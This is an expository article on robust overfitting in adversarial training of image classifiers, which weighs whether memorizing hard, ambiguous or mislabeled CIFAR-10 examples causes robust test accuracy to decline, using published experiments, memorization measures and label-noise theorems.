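# Memorization of hard and mislabeled examples as a cause of robust overfitting

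## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and memorization

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Small changes to the pixels, too faint for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer. An image changed in this way is an adversarial example. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm perturbs each training image to raise the network's error, and the network trains on the perturbed image instead of the original.

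Adversarial training works, but partway through training, accuracy on perturbed test images often stops rising and starts to fall, even as accuracy on perturbed training images keeps climbing. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and they still disagree about its cause. Much of the disagreement is about whether unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labeled training images cause the drop in test accuracy once the network has fitted them.

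### The training objective

Most of this research starts from a min-max problem that Madry and colleagues set out in 2017:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean training image, $y_i$ its label, and $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the labeled class a low probability. The inner maximization searches for the perturbed image $x_i'$ with the highest loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, researchers usually set the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ to 8/255, so each color value can change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

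The perturbed image keeps the clean image's label, which is "one-hot", meaning that it puts all the probability on a single class. One family of explanations for robust overfitting depends on this convention being a mistake.

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the step

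$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x' + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),y))\big)$$

Each step computes how the loss changes with every pixel value, moves each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which brings any value outside the budget back within it. Ten steps with $\alpha$ = 2/255 is typical. The weights change after every batch, so the attack must be rerun from scratch each time an image is used, and the network rarely trains on the same perturbed image twice.

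TRADES, a widely used variant that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits the loss in two:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\beta\cdot\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big)\Big\}$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the predictions for the clean and the perturbed image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. TRADES uses the dataset's label only in the first term.

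Robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the attack used. A network can withstand one gradient attack without being robust, and then fail under a stronger attack (false robustness). To guard against this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that need no hand-tuning, the third is an existing attack called FAB, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

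### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described and named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Madry and colleagues for 200 epochs (full passes through the training images) and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. This was unexpected because in ordinary deep learning, test error generally keeps falling, or at least does not rise, as the network comes to fit its training set perfectly.

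The effect also appeared on other datasets. Robust test error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes), and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The ImageNet figures are noisy and come from further training of a model that others had already released. Robust test error also rose with TRADES, from 45.0% to 50.6% on CIFAR-10.

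Robust overfitting can begin without a sudden cut in the learning rate, though a low learning rate may well contribute. Its onset often coincides with a cut, but on SVHN it began before any cut, which Rice and colleagues attributed to their lower initial learning rate. Schedules that lowered the rate gradually gave smoother test error curves, but these still turned upward.

The simplest remedy, early stopping, was the one that worked. It keeps the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) that does best on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 42.3% robust error, slightly better than the 43.4% originally reported for TRADES against the same kind of attack. Penalties on large weights, cutout (which masks part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) did no better than early stopping. Larger networks had lower robust error but still showed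 a wide gap between the best and last checkpoints.

Robust overfitting differs from "catastrophic overfitting", a failure of training with single-step attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist only the weak attack used in training, and testing with a stronger attack reveals the failure even on the training images. Robust overfitting occurs even under the attack used in training, and it can be detected only on held-out images.

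Yinpeng Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) provide a baseline in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with PGD on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon$ = 8/255, again for 200 epochs with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. PGD-10 and PGD-1000 are PGD attacks with 10 and 1,000 steps.

| Test accuracy (%) | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Change |
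|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 83.75 | 84.82 | +1.07 |
| PGD-10 | 52.64 | 44.92 | −7.72 |
| PGD-1000 | 51.22 | 42.74 | −8.48 |
| AutoAttack | 47.74 | 41.84 | −5.90 |

Robust accuracy fell less under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, but the drop was still large, so it is not an artifact of a weak test. Clean accuracy rose by about a point over the same period, so whatever the network was fitting late in training did not hurt its performance on unperturbed images. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues chose the checkpoint in the "best" column by its PGD-10 score on the test set itself, which slightly inflates its results. The bias is probably small, because Rice and colleagues found that choosing a checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images gave 46.9% robust error, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint by test score.

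The decline also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), it is much weaker at $\epsilon$ = 2/255 than at 8/255, and any explanation of robust overfitting has to account for this difference. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training and names memorization among the suspected causes.

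### What memorization means

In everyday use, a network has memorized an example if it gets the example right without having found any general rule. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a quantity. Take a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, a dataset $S$, and an example $(x_i,y_i)$ in it. Then

$$\text{memorization of example } i \;=\; p_{\text{with}}(i)-p_{\text{without}}(i)$$

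where $p_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the probability that a network gives $x_i$ the label $y_i$ after $\mathcal{A}$ has trained it on all of $S$, and $p_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the same probability after training on $S$ minus that one example. Both are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the network's starting weights. Suppose networks that trained on a certain photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks that never saw it do so 15% of the time. Its memorization value is then 0.8. A typical photograph of a cat would score near zero, because the other cats in the dataset are enough to get it right.

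Feldman argued that ordinary accuracy can depend on memorization. He modeled each class as a mixture of subpopulations, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. The class "bird", for example, includes many species photographed from many angles. In a dataset of $n$ images, some rare subpopulations will contribute exactly one image. If such a subpopulation makes up roughly $1/n$ of all images, more of its members will appear at test time, and memorizing the single training example helps classify them. If the image is instead an outlier, memorizing it gains almost nothing. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from one example, so the best policy is to memorize both kinds of image.

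Feldman gave a numerical example with 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $k$-th most common has frequency proportional to $1/k$). About 17% of the samples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and an algorithm that does not fit these samples well has an error roughly 7 percentage points above the best possible.

Measuring the quantity directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead estimated it by training 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and comparing, for each image, the networks trained with it and those trained without it. They found 18,099 of the 50,000 training images with a value above 0.25. They then identified memorized training images that strongly raised accuracy on at least one test image of the same class, and retrained without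 them. Test accuracy dropped from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 test images that those training images had influenced, where accuracy went from 72.14% to 45.38%. This is direct evidence that memorizing some unusual images improves test accuracy.

This argument requires most labels to be correct. Feldman noted that memorizing a wrong label can do harm when the image belongs to a well-populated group whose other members would have led the model to the correct label. The argument also concerns only clean accuracy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, tracked the atypical images of CIFAR-100 through adversarial training and found that clean accuracy on the corresponding test images rose to about 40%, while robust accuracy on them stayed near 10% throughout. The argument therefore does not seem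 to extend to robust accuracy.

Much of the literature on robust overfitting also uses "memorization" more loosely than Feldman did. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues mostly use it to mean that a network has fitted labels it could not have inferred. In their clearest case, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy on perturbed images, whereas PGD training failed to converge. Both used the same kind of network, so PGD training did not fail for lack of capacity. These experiments do not compare networks trained with and without a given example, as Feldman's definition does, and a claim that "memorization causes robust overfitting" may rest only on a falling training loss.

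### Two ways to call an example difficult

The same looseness affects the word "hard". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, record the loss on the perturbed version of each image at every epoch, average it over the whole run, and rank the images:

$$d(x)=\Pr\big(\bar{\mathcal{L}}(x)<\bar{\mathcal{L}}(\tilde{x})\big)+\tfrac12\Pr\big(\bar{\mathcal{L}}(x)=\bar{\mathcal{L}}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

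with $\tilde{x}$ a random member of the training set. In words, $d(x)$ is the share of training images with a higher average loss than $x$, with ties counting half, so the hardest images score near 0 and the easiest near 1. Liu and colleagues report that the network's architecture and the length of training hardly affect the ranking, and they treat it as a property of the image under a given attack. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues found something similar when they ranked images by the loss of two independently trained networks. The two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical order.

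*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) groups images by their loss at a given point in training. Images with a loss above a chosen threshold are large-loss and those below it are small-loss, so the same image can move between the groups as training goes on.

The same image can count as hard under one definition and as small-loss under the other. Suppose a photograph's loss stays at 3 for a hundred epochs and drops to 0.5 after the learning-rate cut. Its average loss places it among the hard examples, but at epoch 150 it is also a small-loss example under any threshold above 0.5. So researchers who blame hard examples and those who blame small-loss examples may, at least sometimes, be blaming the same photographs. The finding of Yu and colleagues, which they present as a contradiction of Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, conflicts with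 that work less than it appears to.

### Atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled images

We cannot tell from a high loss or a high memorization value why an image is unusual. Feldman and Zhang describe images with memorization values near 1 as atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled, and Liu and colleagues found a similar mixture among their hardest images. The distinction matters because each kind of image needs different treatment.

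A mislabeled image has the wrong label, such as a photograph of a truck labeled "ship". The remedy is to correct the label or drop the image. An ambiguous image is one on which people disagree, perhaps because it is blurred or shows two things at once. No single class is the right answer, so a soft label, which spreads the probability over several classes, describes it better. An atypical image has a correct label but looks unlike the rest of its class. Xu and colleagues give the example of a plate in CIFAR-100 that looks very much like an apple. By Feldman's argument, such an image may be worth keeping. However, as *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) points out, mislabeled images and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training, so a filter meant to remove mislabeled images will tend to remove useful rare ones too.

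These facts all concern the clean image, but a separate claim concerns the perturbed one. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that even if the clean dataset had no labeling errors, a perturbation could change what an image shows, for example by making a clear cat slightly less clear, while the training procedure keeps the original label. This mismatch is implicit label noise. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues likewise say that one-hot labels can be noisy for perturbed images even when the dataset's own labels are correct.

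### The competing explanations

Liu and colleagues argue that robust overfitting occurs because the network fits hard images late in training, which makes it less robust on all other images. A narrower version of this view attributes robust overfitting to wrong labels already in the dataset. Evidence for this version comes from experiments in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), where fitting such labels raised error under attack much faster than ordinary test error.

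Chengyu Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to giving the perturbed image the original image's label, which no longer fits it. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues also blame labels, arguing that the network memorizes one-hot labels that are too confident for images near a class boundary. Yu and colleagues blame small-loss examples, which the network already fits easily despite the attack.

Other explanations of robust overfitting do not depend on a particular group of images. According to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), cutting the learning rate upsets a balance between the network's training and the attack, and the network then memorizes fragile patterns that do not generalize to test images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* argues that late in training, the network discards features that several classes share and that had helped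 make it robust.

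## The view that the network fits hard examples late in training

In ordinary training, with no examples removed, reweighted or relabeled, the cross-entropy loss gives a reason to suspect that hard examples contribute to robust overfitting. Its gradient with respect to the score of an image's labeled class has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently gives that class. This magnitude is 0.01 for an image at $p=0.99$ and 0.8 for one at $p=0.2$, which is eighty times as large. So once the network has fitted the easy images, the hard ones supply most of the gradient that updates its weights. The evidence is more mixed on whether fitting them also lowers robust test accuracy.

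### Confident labels near a class boundary

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues start with images close to a decision boundary, where the network's prediction switches from one class to another. For example, a network might assign a photograph of a cat a 60% probability of "cat" and 40% of "dog", and an attack with a budget of 8/255 might lower "cat" to 20%. Low confidence would be reasonable for such an image, but with a one-hot label, cross-entropy reaches zero only if the network assigns 100% to "cat" at every point within the budget. The network can't do this for much of training. It eventually does so by memorizing the label, and Dong and colleagues hypothesize that this memorization reduces robustness on test images.

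On this account, robust overfitting would occur on CIFAR-10 even if every label were correct. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that robust overfitting disappears in their runs when the perturbation budget is small, with both PGD training and TRADES. The hypothesis predicts this because a small perturbation rarely moves an image to a boundary. But a smaller budget also makes the task easier, so most other explanations predict it too.

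The second is the agreement between independently trained networks on which examples have high loss. The Kendall coefficient is the share of image pairs that both networks put in the same order by loss, minus the share they order differently. It was 0.85 for two networks that differed only in their random seed, which means they agreed on about 92% of pairs. For two different architectures, a ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-28-10, it was 0.78, which means they agreed on about 89%.

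This agreement makes it unlikely that hard examples are an accident of the starting weights, but it doesn't show that their labels are unsuitable. A photograph can be hard for every network because it is dark or badly cropped, or because it shows a deer that looks like a horse, and "deer" may still be the right target. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues also display some of the images with the highest loss and describe them as difficult to recognize and possibly mislabeled. That is suggestive, but a few images from the top of the ranking are weak evidence about the thousands ranked below them.

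### What a network can memorize under attack

The hypothesis also requires that networks can memorize perturbed images. This is harder than memorizing clean ones, because the network has to assign the same label throughout a small region around each image. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested this in the random-label experiment, using a WRN-28-10 and a ten-step attack at 8/255. TRADES memorized the random labels, but PGD training did not.

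The TRADES figures depend on the training recipe. Without regularization, the network reached 99.55% accuracy on perturbed training images with random labels and 99.65% with true labels. With random cropping and flipping plus weight decay (a penalty on large weights), accuracy fell to 69.62% with random labels and 97.28% with true labels. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues conclude that regularizers do not significantly affect the ability to memorize, but the 30-point drop for random labels looks significant. Adversarial training ordinarily uses these regularizers, so in realistic conditions the network memorizes random labels much less completely than it can without them.

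Why does PGD training fail? Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tried larger networks, a weaker attack, other optimizers and other learning rates, and none of these helped. They trace the failure to unstable gradients. Write $\mathcal{J}$ for the loss on the perturbed image and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on the clean one, and compare the gradients at two settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ \|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\|+2\epsilon K$$

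Here $K$ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the input moves. If the two settings are almost identical, the first term on the right is close to zero, but $2\epsilon K$ stays the same size. Intuitively, after a tiny change in the weights, the attack may produce a quite different perturbed image, which makes the gradient jump.

The upper bound shows only that such jumps are possible, so they also tested whether the jumps occur. They slightly changed the weights of a newly initialized network and recomputed the gradients. The gradients changed abruptly for PGD training but smoothly for TRADES and the clean loss. The jumps matter more when labels are wrong. In a run with 80% label noise, correctly labeled images initially produced stronger gradients than mislabeled ones under standard training, which gave the network a signal to learn from. Under PGD training, the two groups produced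 about equally strong gradients from the beginning.

TRADES avoids the problem and converges on random labels because the first term of its loss uses clean images. During roughly the first 25 epochs, its accuracy rose on clean images but not on perturbed ones, so it memorized the clean images first and then extended their labels to nearby perturbed images. PGD training also converged on random labels when Yinpeng Dong and colleagues started it with a clean loss and gradually replaced that with the loss on perturbed images. Without this change, it converged at a perturbation budget of 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above.

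These results show that a network can memorize labels under attack, but they are much weaker evidence that memorization causes robust overfitting, and one comparison suggests otherwise. TRADES is much better than PGD training at memorizing random labels, yet it overfits less on the real ones. Over three runs with a ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by an average of 7.71 points between the best and last checkpoints with PGD training, and by 2.77 points with TRADES. So the capacity to memorize arbitrary labels doesn't predict how badly a method overfits. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that TRADES applies the one-hot label only to the clean image, where the label is least objectionable.

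The runs with partly random labels are closer to the real case. When Yinpeng Dong and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the wrong ones, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened as they randomized more. With no labels randomized, robust test accuracy still peaked and then fell. CIFAR-10 under attack thus behaves somewhat like a dataset with bad labels. But overfitting in general produces a rise followed by a fall, so the pattern doesn't show that labels are the cause.

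### Easy images first, hard images last

Liu and colleagues used the difficulty score $d(x)$, which runs from 0 for the hardest image to 1 for the easiest, to divide the CIFAR-10 training set into ten groups of about 5,000 images each. They then trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on the whole set and plotted the average loss of four of the groups throughout that single run.

Early in training, the loss of the easiest group fell much faster than that of the others. Late in training, the losses of the hardest group and of the group with scores between 0.3 and 0.4 fell fastest. Robust test error rose during the same period. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network's attempt to fit hard perturbed images causes the overfitting.

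The same order appeared inside the network. Activations in the second-to-last layer, which earlier work had linked to features that attacks cannot easily distort, first grew large for the easy images. Late in training, activations for the harder groups grew faster and narrowed the gap.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar pattern with a larger network, WRN-28-10, and a cruder measure of difficulty. They counted how often the network misclassified each image during training, then followed the 10,000 images with the most errors and the 10,000 with the fewest. At epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten, robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the hard images began to rise at the same point, while accuracy on the easy images did not change. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute most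 of the decline in robust test accuracy to the hard images.

The pattern also grows with the strength of the attack. Lee and colleagues trained networks with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The larger the budget, the more steeply accuracy on hard images rose after the cut, and the more test accuracy fell. With no attack, test accuracy fell only marginally. They also found that an attack mainly affects images that were already hard. The average distance between the network's prediction and the one-hot label stayed small at every budget for the 10,000 easiest images, but increased sharply with the budget for the 10,000 hardest.

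Two research groups made these observations using different networks and different measures of difficulty, and their results agree. The observations seem reliable as a description of what happens late in adversarial training.

### Problems with the timing argument

In Lee and colleagues' run, both changes began when the learning rate dropped, so their timing doesn't show that one caused the other. A smaller learning rate lets a network fit fine details that it couldn't fit with larger steps. The drop could easily have raised accuracy on hard images and lowered test robustness through separate mechanisms. A run like the one on SVHN, where robust overfitting began before any cut in the learning rate, would be more informative. If the loss on hard images also began to fall faster at that point, a learning rate cut could not explain the coincidence.

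A second problem is that hard images would be the last to improve in almost any training run. The loss on the easiest images is already near zero by epoch 100, so any further improvement has to come from images the network still gets wrong, which are by definition the hard ones. We would see the same curves if fitting hard images were harmless. It mostly is harmless in standard training, where networks routinely fit nearly all of their training images, including the hard ones, and clean test accuracy hardly suffers. Feldman and Zhang found that fitting hard images can even improve clean test accuracy.

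The comparison with easy images is also incomplete, because Lee and colleagues plotted the 10,000 hardest images, the 10,000 easiest and the average over the whole training set, but didn't plot the 30,000 in between separately. Flat accuracy on the easiest 10,000 is good evidence that those images aren't responsible, but Liu and colleagues' curves suggest that at least some of the middle 30,000 change late as well. The group with scores between 0.3 and 0.4, which contains images of fairly ordinary difficulty, was among the fastest to improve.

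The effect of the perturbation budget is harder to dismiss, since late fitting and robust overfitting increase together as the budget grows. But a larger budget also makes robust features harder to learn in general, and it leaves more images unfitted when the learning rate drops. Late fitting and overfitting would therefore tend to increase together whether or not one causes the other.

### The held-out test

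Lee and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on timing. They took the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and trained two networks, one on all 50,000 images and one on the other 45,000. They then tested both networks on the 5,000 hard images under attack. The network trained on those images reached up to 100% accuracy, while the other scored about 0%. When they repeated the experiment with the 5,000 easiest images, the network that hadn't been trained on them still classified many correctly.

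This measure compares networks trained with and without the examples, so it is much closer to Feldman's definition of memorization than a falling training loss is. A difference of nearly 100 points is about the largest possible. Lee and colleagues conclude that hard images have a "memorization property" that normal images lack.

The 0% figure is less surprising than it looks. Lee and colleagues selected these 5,000 images because networks kept getting them wrong. The same images tend to be hard for different networks, so a new network not trained on them should get them wrong too. At the end of ordinary PGD training, Lee and colleagues' network classified 50.25% of test images correctly under a PGD attack. If about half of the training images would also be misclassified when held out, there would be roughly 25,000 such images. A new network would classify almost none of the 5,000 most persistently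 misclassified ones correctly, whether or not they had anything else in common.

A random set of 5,000 images would have been a useful third case. By the same reasoning, a network trained without those images should classify about half of them correctly under attack, and one trained on them should classify nearly all of them correctly. The memorization effect would then be large even for an average image.

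Under Feldman's definition, the average memorization value over a training set is roughly the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy, because a training image is no different from a test image to a network that hasn't trained on it. For the TRADES network that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained on true labels with augmentation and weight decay, that difference was 15 points on clean images and 48 points on perturbed ones, which gives average memorization values of about 0.15 and 0.48. If every image were either fully memorized or not memorized at all, the network would have memorized about 24,000 images under attack, far more than the hardest 5,000 or 10,000. Memorization on that scale looks more like the normal way of fitting perturbed images than something specific to hard ones.

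The experiment probably also overstates how much each hard image depends on memorization. Feldman's definition leaves out one image at a time, whereas Lee and colleagues left out 5,000 similar ones together. Suppose the dataset contains 30 hard photographs of frogs half hidden by leaves. A network that has seen 29 of them may recognize the last one, but a network that has seen none probably won't. Lee and colleagues also report that their hard set is highly imbalanced, and they count bird, cat, deer, dog and frog as the hard classes. Removing the hard set therefore takes away a disproportionate share of what the network could have learned about those animals.

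### How many hard images have the wrong label

Liu and colleagues describe the easiest images as looking very much alike and the hardest as far more varied, with some ambiguous or even incorrectly labeled. Given CIFAR-10's known rate of label errors, wrong labels are very unlikely to make up most of the hard set. If they did, robust overfitting would be a data-cleaning problem.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious test images and asked people to check them. These checks confirmed errors in about 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set. At that rate, the 50,000 training images would include about 270 wrong labels. Even if all of them were among the 10,000 hardest images, they would make up less than 3% of that group. The estimate is probably low, because nobody checked the images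 that the algorithm hadn't flagged. But the true rate would have to be almost twenty times as high for wrong labels to account for even half of the 10,000.

Disagreement between people is much more common than outright error. Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human judgments on each test image for CIFAR-10H, and roughly 95% matched the official label. Wei and colleagues (2022) had three people label every training image for CIFAR-10N. The combined label differed from the official one for about 9% of images, and at least one of the three people disagreed with the official label for about 40%. These figures include careless answers as well as real doubt. Still, 40% of the training set is 20,000 images, so CIFAR-10 has enough ambiguity to cover a large part of the hard set. These totals don't show how far the images that people dispute overlap with those that networks find hard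 under attack.

Two of Lee and colleagues' experiments tested whether the labels on hard images carry useful information. In one, standard training on only the hardest 10,000 images gave a clean test accuracy of 77.60%, compared with 78.46% for the easiest 10,000. These results would hardly be so close if most of the hard images had wrong labels. In the other, PGD training on 10,000 hard images reached only 19.92% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy of 8.68% was below the 10% expected from guessing. Most of these images appear to have usable labels until an attack perturbs them, which supports Yinpeng Dong and colleagues' version of the hypothesis over one about wrong labels in the dataset.

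In the other experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones and trained on the full dataset with PGD. They tested robustness with a PGD attack and with A³, a stronger adaptive attack.

| Test accuracy at the end of training (%) | Original labels | Random labels on the 5,000 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.82 | 82.31 |
| PGD attack | 50.25 | 49.32 |
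| A³ attack | 46.07 | 45.67 |

The fall of 4.5 points in clean accuracy is further evidence that most of the original labels were right, because scrambling labels that were already wrong would have had little effect. More strikingly, robust accuracy fell by less than a point, even though Lee and colleagues had put wrong labels on roughly 4,500 images, or 9% of the training set. With TRADES it fell by a similarly small amount. The correct labels on the hardest images seem to have helped robustness little more than random ones did.

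This result fits the hard-example view's claim that a network learns nothing robust from these images and merely memorizes them. But it counts against the idea that wrong labels in themselves cause the damage, because thousands more of them should then have caused much more. Which images carry the wrong labels also matters. When Lee and colleagues scrambled the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead, robust accuracy declined steadily during training. A likely reason is that a wrong label on a typical ship contradicts the labels of thousands of similar ships, while a wrong label on a strange-looking bird contradicts very few.

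If few of the hard images are mislabeled, many of the rest must be ambiguous or atypical. Feldman argues that memorizing atypical images can help a network classify similar rare images at test time. That argument concerns clean accuracy, though, and memorizing an atypical image need not help under attack. Xu and colleagues connect memorization with the behavior of adversarial training, and they used their findings to design a training algorithm called BAT. But even if memorizing atypical images didn't improve robustness at all, that wouldn't explain why robust accuracy should fall. A network could in principle memorize a few thousand atypical images without doing worse on the others, so the hard-example view also needs a reason why fitting one image would make the network easier to attack on another.

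## Why fitting hard or mislabeled examples could cost robustness

Fitting one image can make a network easier to attack on another if the two images are close enough. Suppose a photograph of a truck is mislabeled "ship", and the network has learned to classify it as a ship. If a second photograph of a truck has similar pixel values, an attacker can change it into the first and get the same classification. The network may still classify every other unperturbed truck correctly, so clean accuracy would not reveal the problem.

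### Wrong labels within reach of an attack

Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this in *How benign is benign overfitting?*. Treat each image as a point in space, and suppose that the images concentrate in $k$ balls of radius $\rho$, each containing a single class. The balls together hold at least a share $c_1$ of all images, and each ball holds at least $c_2/k$. Now draw $n$ training images at random and flip each label with probability $\eta$. If

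$$n\ \ge\ \frac{k}{\eta\,c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all $n$ labels has an error of at least $c_1$ under attacks of size $2\rho$.

The proof starts from the fact that a random training image lands in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/k$. The chance that none of the $n$ images does so is at most $e^{-\eta c_2 n/k}$. The condition on $n$ makes this chance so small that every ball very probably contains a mislabeled image. Any two points in a ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an attack of that size can move any test image in the ball onto the mislabeled one, where the classifier gives the wrong answer because it has fitted the wrong label.

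For example, suppose that all images fall into 100 equally common balls and that 1% of labels are wrong. With $\delta = 0.05$, the condition requires about 76,000 training images, roughly 760 of them mislabeled. Attacks of size $2\rho$ then succeed on every test image. Clean error can still be essentially zero, because a classifier can fit the wrong labels by being wrong only at those points.

Adversarial training should make each memorized wrong label more harmful. A network that fits a wrong label under a perturbation budget of $\epsilon$ predicts that label everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the mislabeled image. It therefore misclassifies test images within $\epsilon$ of that image even without an attack, and an attacker with the same budget can make it misclassify test images up to $2\epsilon$ away.

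Real photographs, though, are rarely packed that tightly. Two different pictures of trucks nearly always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one of their 3,072 color values, so an attack with a budget of 8/255 could reach the region around a mislabeled truck only from a near-duplicate. If wrong labels damage robustness on CIFAR-10, they must do so mostly through the features the network learns to fit them.

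Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset in which they controlled how much the images varied. They took one 0 and one 1 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one or the other. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a small network without adversarial training, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at 64/255.

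When the added noise was weak, the images of each digit were almost identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and error under attack stayed low. With noise of variance 1, the network could tell individual images apart by their random specks, and it fitted the wrong labels too. Over a range of flip rates, test error then stayed very close to zero while error under attack jumped.

As the theorem predicts, most of the adversarial examples also clustered around mislabeled training images of the opposite class in the network's internal representation. By iteration 20, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than at iteration 160, when it had fitted both. Robustness was therefore better before the network memorized the wrong labels, as we would expect if memorizing them causes robust overfitting. However, the experiment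 used ordinary rather than adversarial training, and its images covered only two digits.

The effect also appears on larger datasets. On the full MNIST set, error under attack rose sharply with the share of random labels, while clean test error grew much more slowly. For CIFAR-10, *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) cites two data points from the earlier results for a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network. An attack of size 0.004 (about 1/255) produced 80% error with 10% label noise, and an attack of size 0.001 produced the same error with 70% label noise. These attacks are tiny because a network with ordinary training has almost no robustness at 8/255, whatever its labels.

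### Why distance alone does not explain the damage

The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues assumes that the data contain dense balls of a single class, and nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 does. Paleka and Sanyal removed this assumption. Choose any bounded region that contains a share $\mu$ of all images, and let $K$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that cover it. If

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8K}{\mu\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

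then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the labels has an error of at least $\mu/4$ under attacks of size $\rho$.

This holds for almost any data, but it requires an unrealistic number of images. $K$ grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. For images the size of MNIST digits and a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that $10^{784}$ training images would be needed, whereas the experiments used about 50,000.

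The theorem probably doesn't explain the two CIFAR-10 measurements either. If it did, shrinking the budget by a factor of 4 would require $4^k$ times as many wrong labels, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the images really vary. The actual factor was 7, so $k$ would be about 1.4, but CIFAR-10 images plainly vary in more than two dimensions.

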